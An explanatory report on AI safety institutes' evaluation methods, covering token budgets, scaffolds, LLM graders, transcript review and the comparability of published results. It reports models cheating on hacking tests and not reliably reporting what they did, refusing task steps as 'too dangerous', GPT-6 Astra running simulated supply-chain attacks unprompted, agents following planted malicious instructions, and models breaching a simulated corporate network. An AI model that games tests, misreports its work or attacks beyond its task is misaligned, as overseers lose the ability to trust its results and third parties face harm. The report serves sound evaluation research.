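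The UK also led a smaller set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The tests used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, and a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each item. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all read the logs in Inspect, which they reported saved much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

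The third exercise tested agents rather than chat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by nine of the Network's members. The American center is not listed among them, although the hacking tests used its version of Cybench.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. The meaning of "safe" varied by task, since an agent passed by refusing a harmful request but failed by refusing an innocent one. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

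In the Canadian team's tests, the smaller model appeared to resist malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the model was worse at following those instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in the language as they improved. A reader who saw only the pass rate could easily conclude that the model was safer in Farsi.

The UK led the hacking tests, in which staff from UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They first ran both models with a shared set-up of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Then they changed one setting at a time. Of the three exercises, this one had the best design for measuring a setting's effect, because any change in the score comes from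 either that setting or chance.

### Token budgets

For those two models, a higher token limit hardly helped. One of them ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. It had been repeating itself, and when the institutes doubled the limit to 5 million, it solved almost nothing more. Seah and colleagues cautioned that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 and published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget rose to 50 million tokens. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so the score depended on the budget the evaluators chose. In *Measuring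 AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI found the same pattern on simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off.

Subjects other than hacking respond differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in these subjects. They kept the same basic scaffold throughout and raised the token budget above the level typical of published tests. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt and counted the best one. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

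| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
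| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures are rough because they come from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks also need careful interpretation, because the usual budgets for those benchmarks are already large. In a later post, *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. An institute that allows 8 million tokens on Terminal-Bench can expect nearly the same score as one that allows 10 million, but an institute that allows only 1 million can't, so readers need to know the actual limit.

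Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, but a report can easily omit them, for example by stating "one attempt per task" when the model submitted a dozen answers during that attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model which answers were wrong and 9.3 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking but not for a patient asking a medical question. When McFadyen and colleagues took the runs without feedback and scored the first or last answer instead of the best one, the success rate fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench.

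A small token budget can also hide how fast AI is improving. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models it had tested by April 2026, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A minister relying on the low-budget figures would have underestimated both the current danger and how quickly it was growing.

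If the log records how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, evaluators can calculate what the score would have been with a lower limit, without repeating the test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method and finds that success on Cybench rises with the budget, while a larger budget brings no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work. Institute A, with its limit of 10 million tokens, could also publish its score at 1 million, and readers could compare that with Institute B's. This would take almost no extra work, though the calculated score is imperfect because a model that knows it has a small budget may work differently.

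A national institute can afford these large budgets. With a budget of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. UK AISI now evaluates models at several budgets and recommends reporting the whole curve of scores against budget. It also asks evaluators to disclose any limit on turns, time or money, because these can stop a model as effectively as a token limit.

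### Prompts, tools and hosting

In the third joint exercise, changing the prompt had a smaller effect than in the pilot. On InterCode, the stronger model solved 67.5% of tasks with the original prompt and 62.0% and 62.8% with two alternatives that told it how to reason. The weaker model solved 56.5% with the original and 55.6% and 50.8% with the alternatives. On Cybench, the average changed by less than two points. The institutes found no statistically significant effect of the prompt overall, so some of these drops may be chance. But the alternatives were fairly ordinary and nobody had spent weeks improving them, so the 9.4-point range on SQuAD2.0 better indicates how much scores can differ when one team works hard on its prompt and another doesn't.

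Removing a tool also had only a modest effect on success rates, which declined somewhat but again not significantly in the overall analysis. The institutes took away either the tool for running Python or the tools for running commands, but both programs remained installed on the test computer, and the agents soon found that they could start one from the other. Token use rose much more sharply. On InterCode, it grew about 13-fold for one model and about 120-fold for the other when the Python tool was removed. With a tighter token budget, removing the tool would probably have lowered scores much further, so readers need to know both the budget and the available tools to judge the effect of either.

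None of the joint exercises compared two complete scaffolds on the same model. UK AISI acknowledges that its budget experiments can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The tool experiment is only weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter, because the agents could easily replace what they had lost. A model without any means of inspecting compiled programs, like the one in Institute B's test, might have no substitute.

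Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered one hacking model's average score on InterCode by about 39%. It barely changed the other's, possibly because that model had additional settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words. An institute that reports only the temperature may therefore leave out the settings that determine its effect. The report attributes the drop to Model E in its analysis but to Model F in its list of key findings, an error that could mislead a busy reader.

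There is much less evidence on hosting. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment. This design could isolate the effect of hosting, but the report's overall findings give no figure for it. In the pilot, the Network listed hosting, hardware and reduced numerical precision among the choices that may change a score, but did not test them individually. The joint exercises therefore do not show how much a change of provider affects a score, although the Network's July 2026 guidance treats such a change as material.

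### When the grader is a language model

Both of the later exercises compared automated grades with human ones. In the multilingual exercise, the language model grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreements arose most often when the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

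Automated grading was worse for agents. In the fraud and leakage tests, one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders had to follow a long series of actions and decide whether the task was malicious at all. In one case, both treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Because the evaluators already knew the kind of task, the French team tried a prompt that no longer asked the grader to identify it, which removes one source of error with no downside.

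Readers can't tell from a disagreement rate how far the score is off. If a grader disagrees with people on 56 of 156 tasks (36%) and wrongly passes all 56, the score is 36 points too high. If it wrongly passes 28 and wrongly fails 28, the score is exactly right, even though 56 grades are wrong. The graders in these exercises were usually too lenient, but there were exceptions. In Farsi, one grader was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on sensitive information. An institute should therefore publish separate counts of wrong passes and wrong failures for each main group of tasks.

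Human grades are also imperfect. Some graders in the agent exercise gave a pass or fail wherever they could, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to judge, which removed it from the comparison. In the same report, the Canadian section gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French section gives it as 60%. Different treatment of unclear cases could explain the gap, but neither section states how its team calculated the rate.

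### What evaluators find in the transcripts

A program that checks for a secret string avoids most disputes about grading, but someone has to examine the transcripts to learn why a model succeeded or failed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. The team includes staff from UK AISI, CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several universities. Evaluators decide what they want to know, collect the logs in a searchable form and read a sample by hand. They then narrow the question to something they can detect, build an automated scanner for it and analyze the results statistically.

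In their running example, a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench. The researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that the model had declined to take key steps it called "too dangerous". It may have had the skill to finish these tasks. A simple search for words such as "sorry" found some of the refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. UK AISI had also found refusals, along with faulty tools, in an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

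Broken tasks can lower a score too. In the third joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts at InterCode and 13% of the other's. A fault didn't always cause the failure, since many tasks had another solution. But in one task the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time.

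Evaluators are more likely to look for such faults when a score seems too low. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling successes as well, particularly those in which the model took suspiciously few steps. The logs also have to be complete. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the most common obstacle to analysis is missing context, such as the instructions or the outcome of an action. An institute that deletes part of its logs to save space may be unable to check a disputed result later.

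### Unintended shortcuts and corrected scores

In July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. All five models analysed tried to cheat in some of their hacking tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for each model, based on 475 attempts per model. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no clear link to ability.

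These rates count attempted cheating, so they don't show how many of the models' solutions were invalid. They are also minimum estimates, because UK AISI searched the transcripts with a language model, which probably missed some cases. Asking the tested models would not have solved the problem, since they didn't reliably report what they had done. UK AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the institute's published scores.

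The American center, CAISI, has looked for the same behavior. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post from late 2025, Hamin and Edelman describe its review of transcripts from several benchmarks. On Cybench, CAISI counted three cases in which GPT-5 found an answer online and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did so. It found none for the other models it checked. Spot checks could easily miss something this rare, so CAISI encourages evaluators to use automated tools, and to describe their review methods when they report results.

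After finding a shortcut, evaluators must decide how to treat the score. METR (2026) had to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR published its time-horizon estimate under two scoring rules, and R&D World reported a third estimate. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, so it isn't directly comparable with UK AISI's 80% figure. The table shows these estimates alongside the version of Institute A's test in which the model got 15 of its 60 correct answers through a loophole.

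| What evaluators do with the shortcuts | Institute A's score | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45 of 100, or 45% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 45 of 85, or 53% | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts attempts that use a shortcut as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting these attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks properly if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving them out removes mostly long, hard tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for something the test was not meant to measure.

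The choice of rule changed METR's estimate by a factor of more than 20. That is an extreme case, but no other setting in these experiments had such a large effect. The twenty-fold increase in token budget changed UK AISI's estimate only about seven-fold. A report should therefore state the share of transcripts checked, the rule the evaluators applied to shortcuts, refusals and broken tasks, and the score before and after the correction. As with dropping faulty tasks, evaluators should choose the rule before they see the scores.

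### How close the exercises come to an interlaboratory comparison

In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard way to find out how much a result depends on who does the measuring is an interlaboratory comparison. Several laboratories measure the same object, or samples from one batch, under conditions agreed in advance. Each works independently and submits its result with its own estimate of uncertainty. The coordinator publishes all the results and their spread. Some comparisons test a written procedure by having every laboratory follow it. Others let each laboratory use its normal methods, to show how much their everyday results differ.

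Metrologists divide the spread into two parts:

total variance = variance between laboratories + variance within one laboratory

An institute working alone can estimate only the variation within its own laboratory. The 2024 pilot gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between laboratories. The standard deviation of the three SQuAD2.0 scores was 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins of error the UK and the US reported. On GSM8K it was 3.4 points at first and 0.9 after Singapore corrected its score. Three laboratories are too few for a precise estimate, and the SQuAD2.0 prompts differed on purpose. Even so, a reader who saw only one institute's SQuAD2.0 result would have been far too confident in predicting another's.

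The pilot is the closest of the three exercises to a real comparison. Three institutes ran the same tests on the same model and published their separate scores, including the one Singapore later corrected. But they had not agreed on a full procedure beforehand, and they worked on the results together before publishing.

The multilingual exercise was much further from an interlaboratory comparison. Singapore produced nearly all the answers, and the other institutes graded different languages, so the results can't show how far two institutes would differ on the same material. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes a related criticism about Kenya, which graded and analyzed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Only the reruns by Japan and Australia resembled an interlaboratory comparison.

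In the agent exercise, three institutes ran the hacking tests. They first checked that their set-ups were consistent, then divided the experiments among themselves. This was an efficient way to study many settings, but it produced very little evidence about differences between the institutes.

The members have moved from comparing independent runs towards sharing software and dividing the work. This prevents accidental differences, but it can also hide mistakes. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code in 2024, they would probably all have reported about 90% on GSM8K. Their agreement would have looked like strong evidence, and nobody would have had reason to look for the error.

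Every institute could take part in a full comparison using an open-weight model, because each could run an identical copy. A coordinator could send out the same tasks with a written procedure and collect the scores and logs before any institute saw the others' results. The institutes could then repeat the test with their own scaffolds, prompts and budgets. The first round would reveal errors like Singapore's, and the second would show how many points those choices change the scores. UK AISI and CAISI have since assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, but results from two institutes can give only a very rough estimate of how much scores would vary across ten.

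## How published institute reports differ

UK AISI and its American counterpart, US AISI (later CAISI), have published test reports in several quite different forms since 2024. The two earliest in this comparison are joint reports. The first, from November 2024, describes tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the second, from December, describes tests of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

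The other three come from UK AISI alone. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combines two years of results. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) accompanies a testing report on how one model behaved without instructions to attack anything outside its test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network named Zero Energy.

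| Report | Model as named | Safeguards | Compared with | Form of the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Upgraded version, released 22 October 2024 | Tested as a subject of their own | The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o | Separate results in four subjects |
| o1, December 2024 | "A version of" o1 | Not among the subjects tested | o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Separate results in three subjects |
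| DeepSeek, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Tested with malicious requests | Four American models | Scores on 19 benchmarks, with costs |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | More than 30 systems, not ranked | Measured by the effort needed to break them | Earlier models and human experts | Best score so far in each subject |
| GPT-6 Astra's behavior, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Cyber classifiers off | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | How often the model attacked in simulations |
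| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Cyber safeguards disabled | GPT-5.6 Sol | Number of runs in which the model took over the network |

Of the six reports, only the two joint ones share a layout. Combining all six in one spreadsheet would be difficult for every column, including the model's name.

### Two institutes in one report

For each joint report, the two institutes tested the same model in the same weeks but ran different tests, which makes their results harder to compare. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the British institute's description of the Sonnet tests as "separate but complementary". The institutes also tested o1 independently, although they helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings.

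If Institute A reports 60% on its own hacking tasks and Institute B reports 45% on a different set, B's tasks may simply be harder. Together, the two figures give readers more information about the model than either would alone, but almost no evidence of whether the institutes would get similar results on the same tasks. In biology, readers could not compare the Sonnet results at all, because MLex found that only the American ones were public.

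The institutes published a lot of detail about their methods. The Sonnet report runs to at least 46 pages. One appendix explains how US AISI developed the language model that graded answers in its safeguard tests, and another gives the grader's prompt. Another team could use the same grader and prompt to check how it scores a new set of answers. The report came out in 2024, before either Canada's institute or STREAM had listed what evaluators should disclose about graders.

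Most people probably saw these results in a much shorter web notice on NIST's site, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The notice offers a "high-level overview" and a "snapshot of the findings", and directs readers to the technical report for more. This becomes a problem when people copy scores from the notice into a comparison without the settings given in the technical report.

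US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that the version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and scaffold to help it recover from errors, and said that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. Comparisons of o1 with other models therefore have to allow for a fault that the released version may not have had.

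Neither institute had to decide whether the companies should release these models. The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of AI agents, records in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* that the institutes reported results for Sonnet but made no statement about its safety or fitness for release. This is consistent with voluntary testing, but it leaves readers to work out what a score means for the public.

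### Which model, and which version of it

Anthropic gave its upgraded model the same name as the one it replaced. The institutes distinguished the new model by stating its release date and calling it "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" throughout their report. A table with a score for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and no release date could refer to either model.

The o1 report is vaguer about which version was tested. It opens with "a version of OpenAI's o1 model" and then calls that version "o1". OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company's own safety report, likewise says the institutes tested "a version of the o1 model". The card also says that OpenAI continuously refines its models, so the tested version may have differed from the released one. The tested version had recorded trouble calling tools, and a reader would want to know whether the released version did too.

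A developer may not want to publish an internal checkpoint name, which would mean little to outsiders anyway. But an institute could give the date it received the model and say whether the developer had confirmed that it matched the released version. If the developer would not confirm this, the institute could report that too.

More precise product names have helped a little. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to confuse than the two Sonnets because their numbers differ. But "GPT-6 Astra" appears in two UK AISI publications, once for a model tested before its release in September 2026 and once for a model in the December report. The shared name alone doesn't establish that both tests used the same checkpoint.

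The descriptions of safeguards are also ambiguous. For the September test, AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's "cyber classifiers", which are filters that block unsanctioned activity. For Zero Energy, it tested the models with their "cyber safeguards disabled". These may describe the same condition, but "safeguards" could also include a model's training to refuse, which turning off a filter does not undo. Suppose Institute A tests a model with no filters that still refuses some tasks, and Institute B receives a special version that refuses nothing. Both could write "safeguards disabled", and B would probably report the higher score.

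### Trends instead of models

AISI intended the Trends Report to show broad trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", so readers cannot use it to compare one company's latest model with a rival's. Its charts plot results by the model's release date, usually with a line that follows the best score so far.

The best-so-far line can only rise or stay level, so it slightly overstates ability. If UK AISI tested five equally able models and each score had a standard error of 4 points, the highest score would, on average, be nearly 5 points above the models' true ability purely by luck. UK AISI reduced this error by running each model ten times on each task, unless a caption says otherwise. Repetition doesn't remove the luck that comes from the choice of tasks, however, so the line can still include a high score from a model that the tasks happened to suit.

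The summary also uses percentages in more than one sense. Models' success rate on tests of self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) rose from 5% to 60%. In biology and chemistry, models now exceed the expert baseline "by up to 60%", a figure relative to the experts' score. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% above them would score about 61%.

UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds gave an "almost 40% increase in average success rate" over a simple scaffold on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. It is unclear from the wording whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, so a reader would have to check the chart. If the simple scaffold solved 40% of the tasks, a relative increase would bring the success rate to nearly 56%, and a percentage-point increase would bring it to nearly 80%. The effect is large either way,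 and the comparison fills part of a gap left by the joint exercises, which never compared two complete scaffolds. UK AISI chose the best scaffold available at each date, so the typical benefit would be smaller.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more informative about graders and human comparisons. Two grading models together score each laboratory protocol on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Staff then had selected protocols tested in a real laboratory. This is a stronger check than asking whether a person agrees with the grader, because a person and a language model can make the same mistake about what would work. How much it proves depends on how many protocols they tested and how they chose them.

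The human baseline is also hard to interpret without its caption. The headline comparison is with "PhD-level experts", but the group included professionals considered equivalent, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. They may be excellent at judging risk but not the best people to answer questions about laboratory technique.

Measures of uncertainty vary too. The charts show standard error bars where these apply, while a study of people writing protocols for recovering viruses uses a confidence interval. In that study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Readers can easily mistake odds for chances. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

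The most serious obstacle to following the trend further is a change in the success rate UK AISI uses. In the Trends Report, it measured the length of hacking task that models complete 50% of the time, and found that this had passed an hour by mid-2025. Its estimates from 2026 use an 80% success rate. Models can manage longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%, so joining the two series would make progress look slower than it was. The larger token budgets in the later work would make it look faster. UK AISI would have to recalculate one series before anyone could calculate a growth rate from both.

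CAISI's DeepSeek report, by contrast, names the models it evaluates. It compares three Chinese models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, both on scores and on the cost of similar performance. It also examines how readily the models repeated Chinese government narratives. A government buyer might want this information, and CAISI could hardly have provided it without naming the models.

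In its headline results, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. The ratio alone could describe rates of 12% and 1% or of 96% and 8%, which would mean very different things to a company deciding whether to use the model.

### Testing what a model chooses to do

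UK AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra addresses a different kind of question: whether the model would attack real targets when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. AI systems had done this in several incidents that year. UK AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so GPT-6 Astra's commands never reached a real computer. The model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

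Much of the usual advice on reporting applies differently to tests of ability and tests of behavior. A refusal hides what evaluators want to measure in a test of ability, but the decision to hold back is part of the result in a test of behavior. If evaluators revised the prompt until the model attacked more often, they would learn how to make it attack but not what it does when left alone. A template with a box for "elicitation effort" therefore needs to state which kind of test was run, since "none" would be a weakness in a test of ability and probably a strength in a test of behavior.

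The absolute rate is also harder to interpret. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a single percentage. By itself, 29.2% could mean 7 of 24 simulations, with a 95% interval of 15% to 49%, or 292 of 1,000, with an interval of 26% to 32%. Anyone quoting the percentage should therefore include the number of simulations.

Even an exact rate would apply only to the scenarios UK AISI wrote. If half of them offered an obvious opportunity for an attack and half did not, a model that attacked in 58.4% of the first half and never in the second would score 29.2% overall. Adding more scenarios without such an opportunity would lower the rate without any change in the model. The comparison with the two older models is more reliable, provided all three faced the same scenarios.

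A second institute would need the scenario instructions, the exact language model that simulated the computers, and the rule for deciding what counts as an attack. Creating a fake identity and publishing malicious code are both worrying, but a strict grader might count only the second. The model being tested may also behave differently if clumsy details reveal that the scenario is simulated.

Readers can now also learn about some of the institute's work from a company's system card. In 2024, OpenAI left the institutes' results out of its system card for o1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has roughly three pages on UK AISI's tests of alignment and of monitorability, which is how well others can detect bad behavior by watching the model work. On 28 September, UK AISI published its own post on the simulated attacks. More people will probably see an institute's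 findings in a company's card, but the company controls how much of the method to include.

### Repeating the Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is the most detailed single test in the group and has the most alarming result. UK AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers belong to three separately managed groups, for corporate, management and research work, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

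The models started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no account on it. They had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research group. Nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with the latter's remaining run lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

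Suppose a second institute wanted to repeat this.

| Part of the test | What UK AISI's test fixes | What the second institute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three named models, with cyber safeguards disabled | OpenAI's help in turning the safeguards off |
| Network | The layout, the main defences, the features switched off and the age of the updates | A working copy |
| Starting point | One outside computer with no account on the network | The same router settings, including a mistake |
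| Instructions | The objective and nothing else | The same scaffold |
| Success | Recovery of one administrator's scrambled password | Nothing more; a program can check it |
| Resources | For GPT-6.2 Astra, a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run | A token limit well above the median |

The second row is the hardest to satisfy because the models found weaknesses that the designers had not intended. Another team could rebuild a planted flaw from a written description, but these weaknesses depend on the exact combination of software and settings, and a team working from a description might remove them by accident. If the models then failed on the new network, that would be weak evidence against UK AISI's result.

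The cost of running the models is a minor obstacle. At the median cost per run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and the median cost was $429, so 11 runs would cost roughly $4,700. Designing a realistic network and having security specialists review it would surely cost far more, but UK AISI could save other institutes that expense by lending them its original network.

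The token limit could change the reported success rate. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs used at least 73.1 million tokens. If a second institute stopped every run at 50 million, the highest limit in UK AISI's earlier experiments on hacking tasks, the model could succeed in at most 6 of 12 runs unless it solved the task with fewer tokens. The first institute would then report a success rate of 100%, and the second would report 50% or less for the same model on the same network.

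The mistake in the router is more awkward because it let models skip the first stage of the test. UK AISI had meant them to break into some outward-facing computers before reaching the protected services inside, but the faulty settings let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and attack those services directly.

The chance of completing the intended test is

P(full attack) = P(breaking in from outside) × P(reaching the goal once inside)

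The 12 successes are good evidence about the second factor on this network, but they don't settle the first. Models that defeated the better-protected services might well have defeated the outer computers too, though this is only a reasonable guess. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router, its failure shows that the opening was not enough by itself, and the gap between the older and newer models remains meaningful.

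A second institute could test UK AISI's measurement by keeping the faulty settings and checking whether it gets the same result. It could also test the broader conclusion by correcting the settings and checking whether the models still get in. If it corrected the router without saying so and got a lower score, readers might wrongly attribute the difference to its scaffold or staff.

UK AISI disclosed several other conditions that bear on what the result means outside the test:

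- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly with the simulation software.
- The computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- There were no real users, no cloud services and none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in most companies.

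The first three probably made the attack easier than it would be against a careful, up-to-date company. The effect of the fourth is less clear. Old equipment often gives attackers a way in, so its absence may have made this network harder to attack than many real ones. UK AISI also expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. Because the errors go in both directions, readers can't get a real-world figure simply by lowering the score.

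Even for this one network, the success rates are somewhat uncertain because there were few runs. The 95% Wilson interval is 76% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs and 74% to 100% for 11 in 11. The results therefore don't show whether either Astra model succeeds more often, although the time and cost figures suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra was more efficient.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute's short account, says that both models succeeded in "every completed run". This wording excludes one GPT-6 Astra run that stopped because of an unrelated fault. Excluding it is sensible, and counting it as a failure would lower the model's score only to 11 of 12. But faults are more likely to interrupt long runs, which may be the ones in which the model is struggling. If an institute lost many runs this way, the score it reported for completed runs would be too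 high.

Shorter accounts omit several of these facts. UK AISI's abstract names the models and states that the safeguards were off and that there was "no intentionally planted route to compromise". That is accurate, but the abstract doesn't mention the unintended route that the router left open. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time about a third of the median, presumably from the fastest run. Both times could be correct. A security manager planning how quickly to respond to an attack might reasonably care about the fastest time, while someone comparing two models should use the median.

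The result also can't show whether OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's, because all three models in the December report are OpenAI's. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, but Zero Energy is a different and harder test. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

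### Whether reports have become fuller

The later reports give more of the facts that matter for agents. Zero Energy's median tokens, time and cost show what one success required, and the account of the router discloses a mistake that weakens the institute's own most dramatic result.

The 2024 reports were broader in scope than Zero Energy. They covered three or four subjects each, compared the new model with several from more than one company, and also disclosed technical problems. Zero Energy gives more detail but covers only one network and three models from one developer. Six publications, five of them wholly or partly from UK AISI, are too few to establish a trend across the Network's ten members.

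The institutes have become more willing to connect results with advice. The joint report on Sonnet made no judgment about release, whereas the NCSC responded to Zero Energy by urging organizations to reassess their defences. That advice did not depend on UK AISI claiming that the models could break into any company. Security teams can act on a plausible warning without the comparable scores needed to rank models.

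Many of the differences between the reports follow from their purposes. A trend report for the public can leave out model names, and a test of spontaneous behavior shouldn't push the model towards an attack. A report for government buyers should include prices.

Some differences seem to reflect the habits of separate teams working at different times, rather than the reports' purposes. UK AISI writes "classifiers turned off" and then "safeguards disabled", and it changes the success rate behind its time horizons from 50% to 80% without a common series linking the two. The phrase "a version of" o1 is another example, although a developer's wish for confidentiality could explain that one. UK AISI could state which layers of protection OpenAI had removed and report both time horizons for the same models without running new tests.

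## When several bodies test the same model

Institutes in different countries can test identical copies of an open-weight model. If their scores differ, the cause must be chance or the way they ran the test. In 2026, British, American and Japanese institutes all tested recent Chinese models. They mostly worked separately, unlike in the Network's joint exercises, so their figures show what readers face when they compare two published scores.

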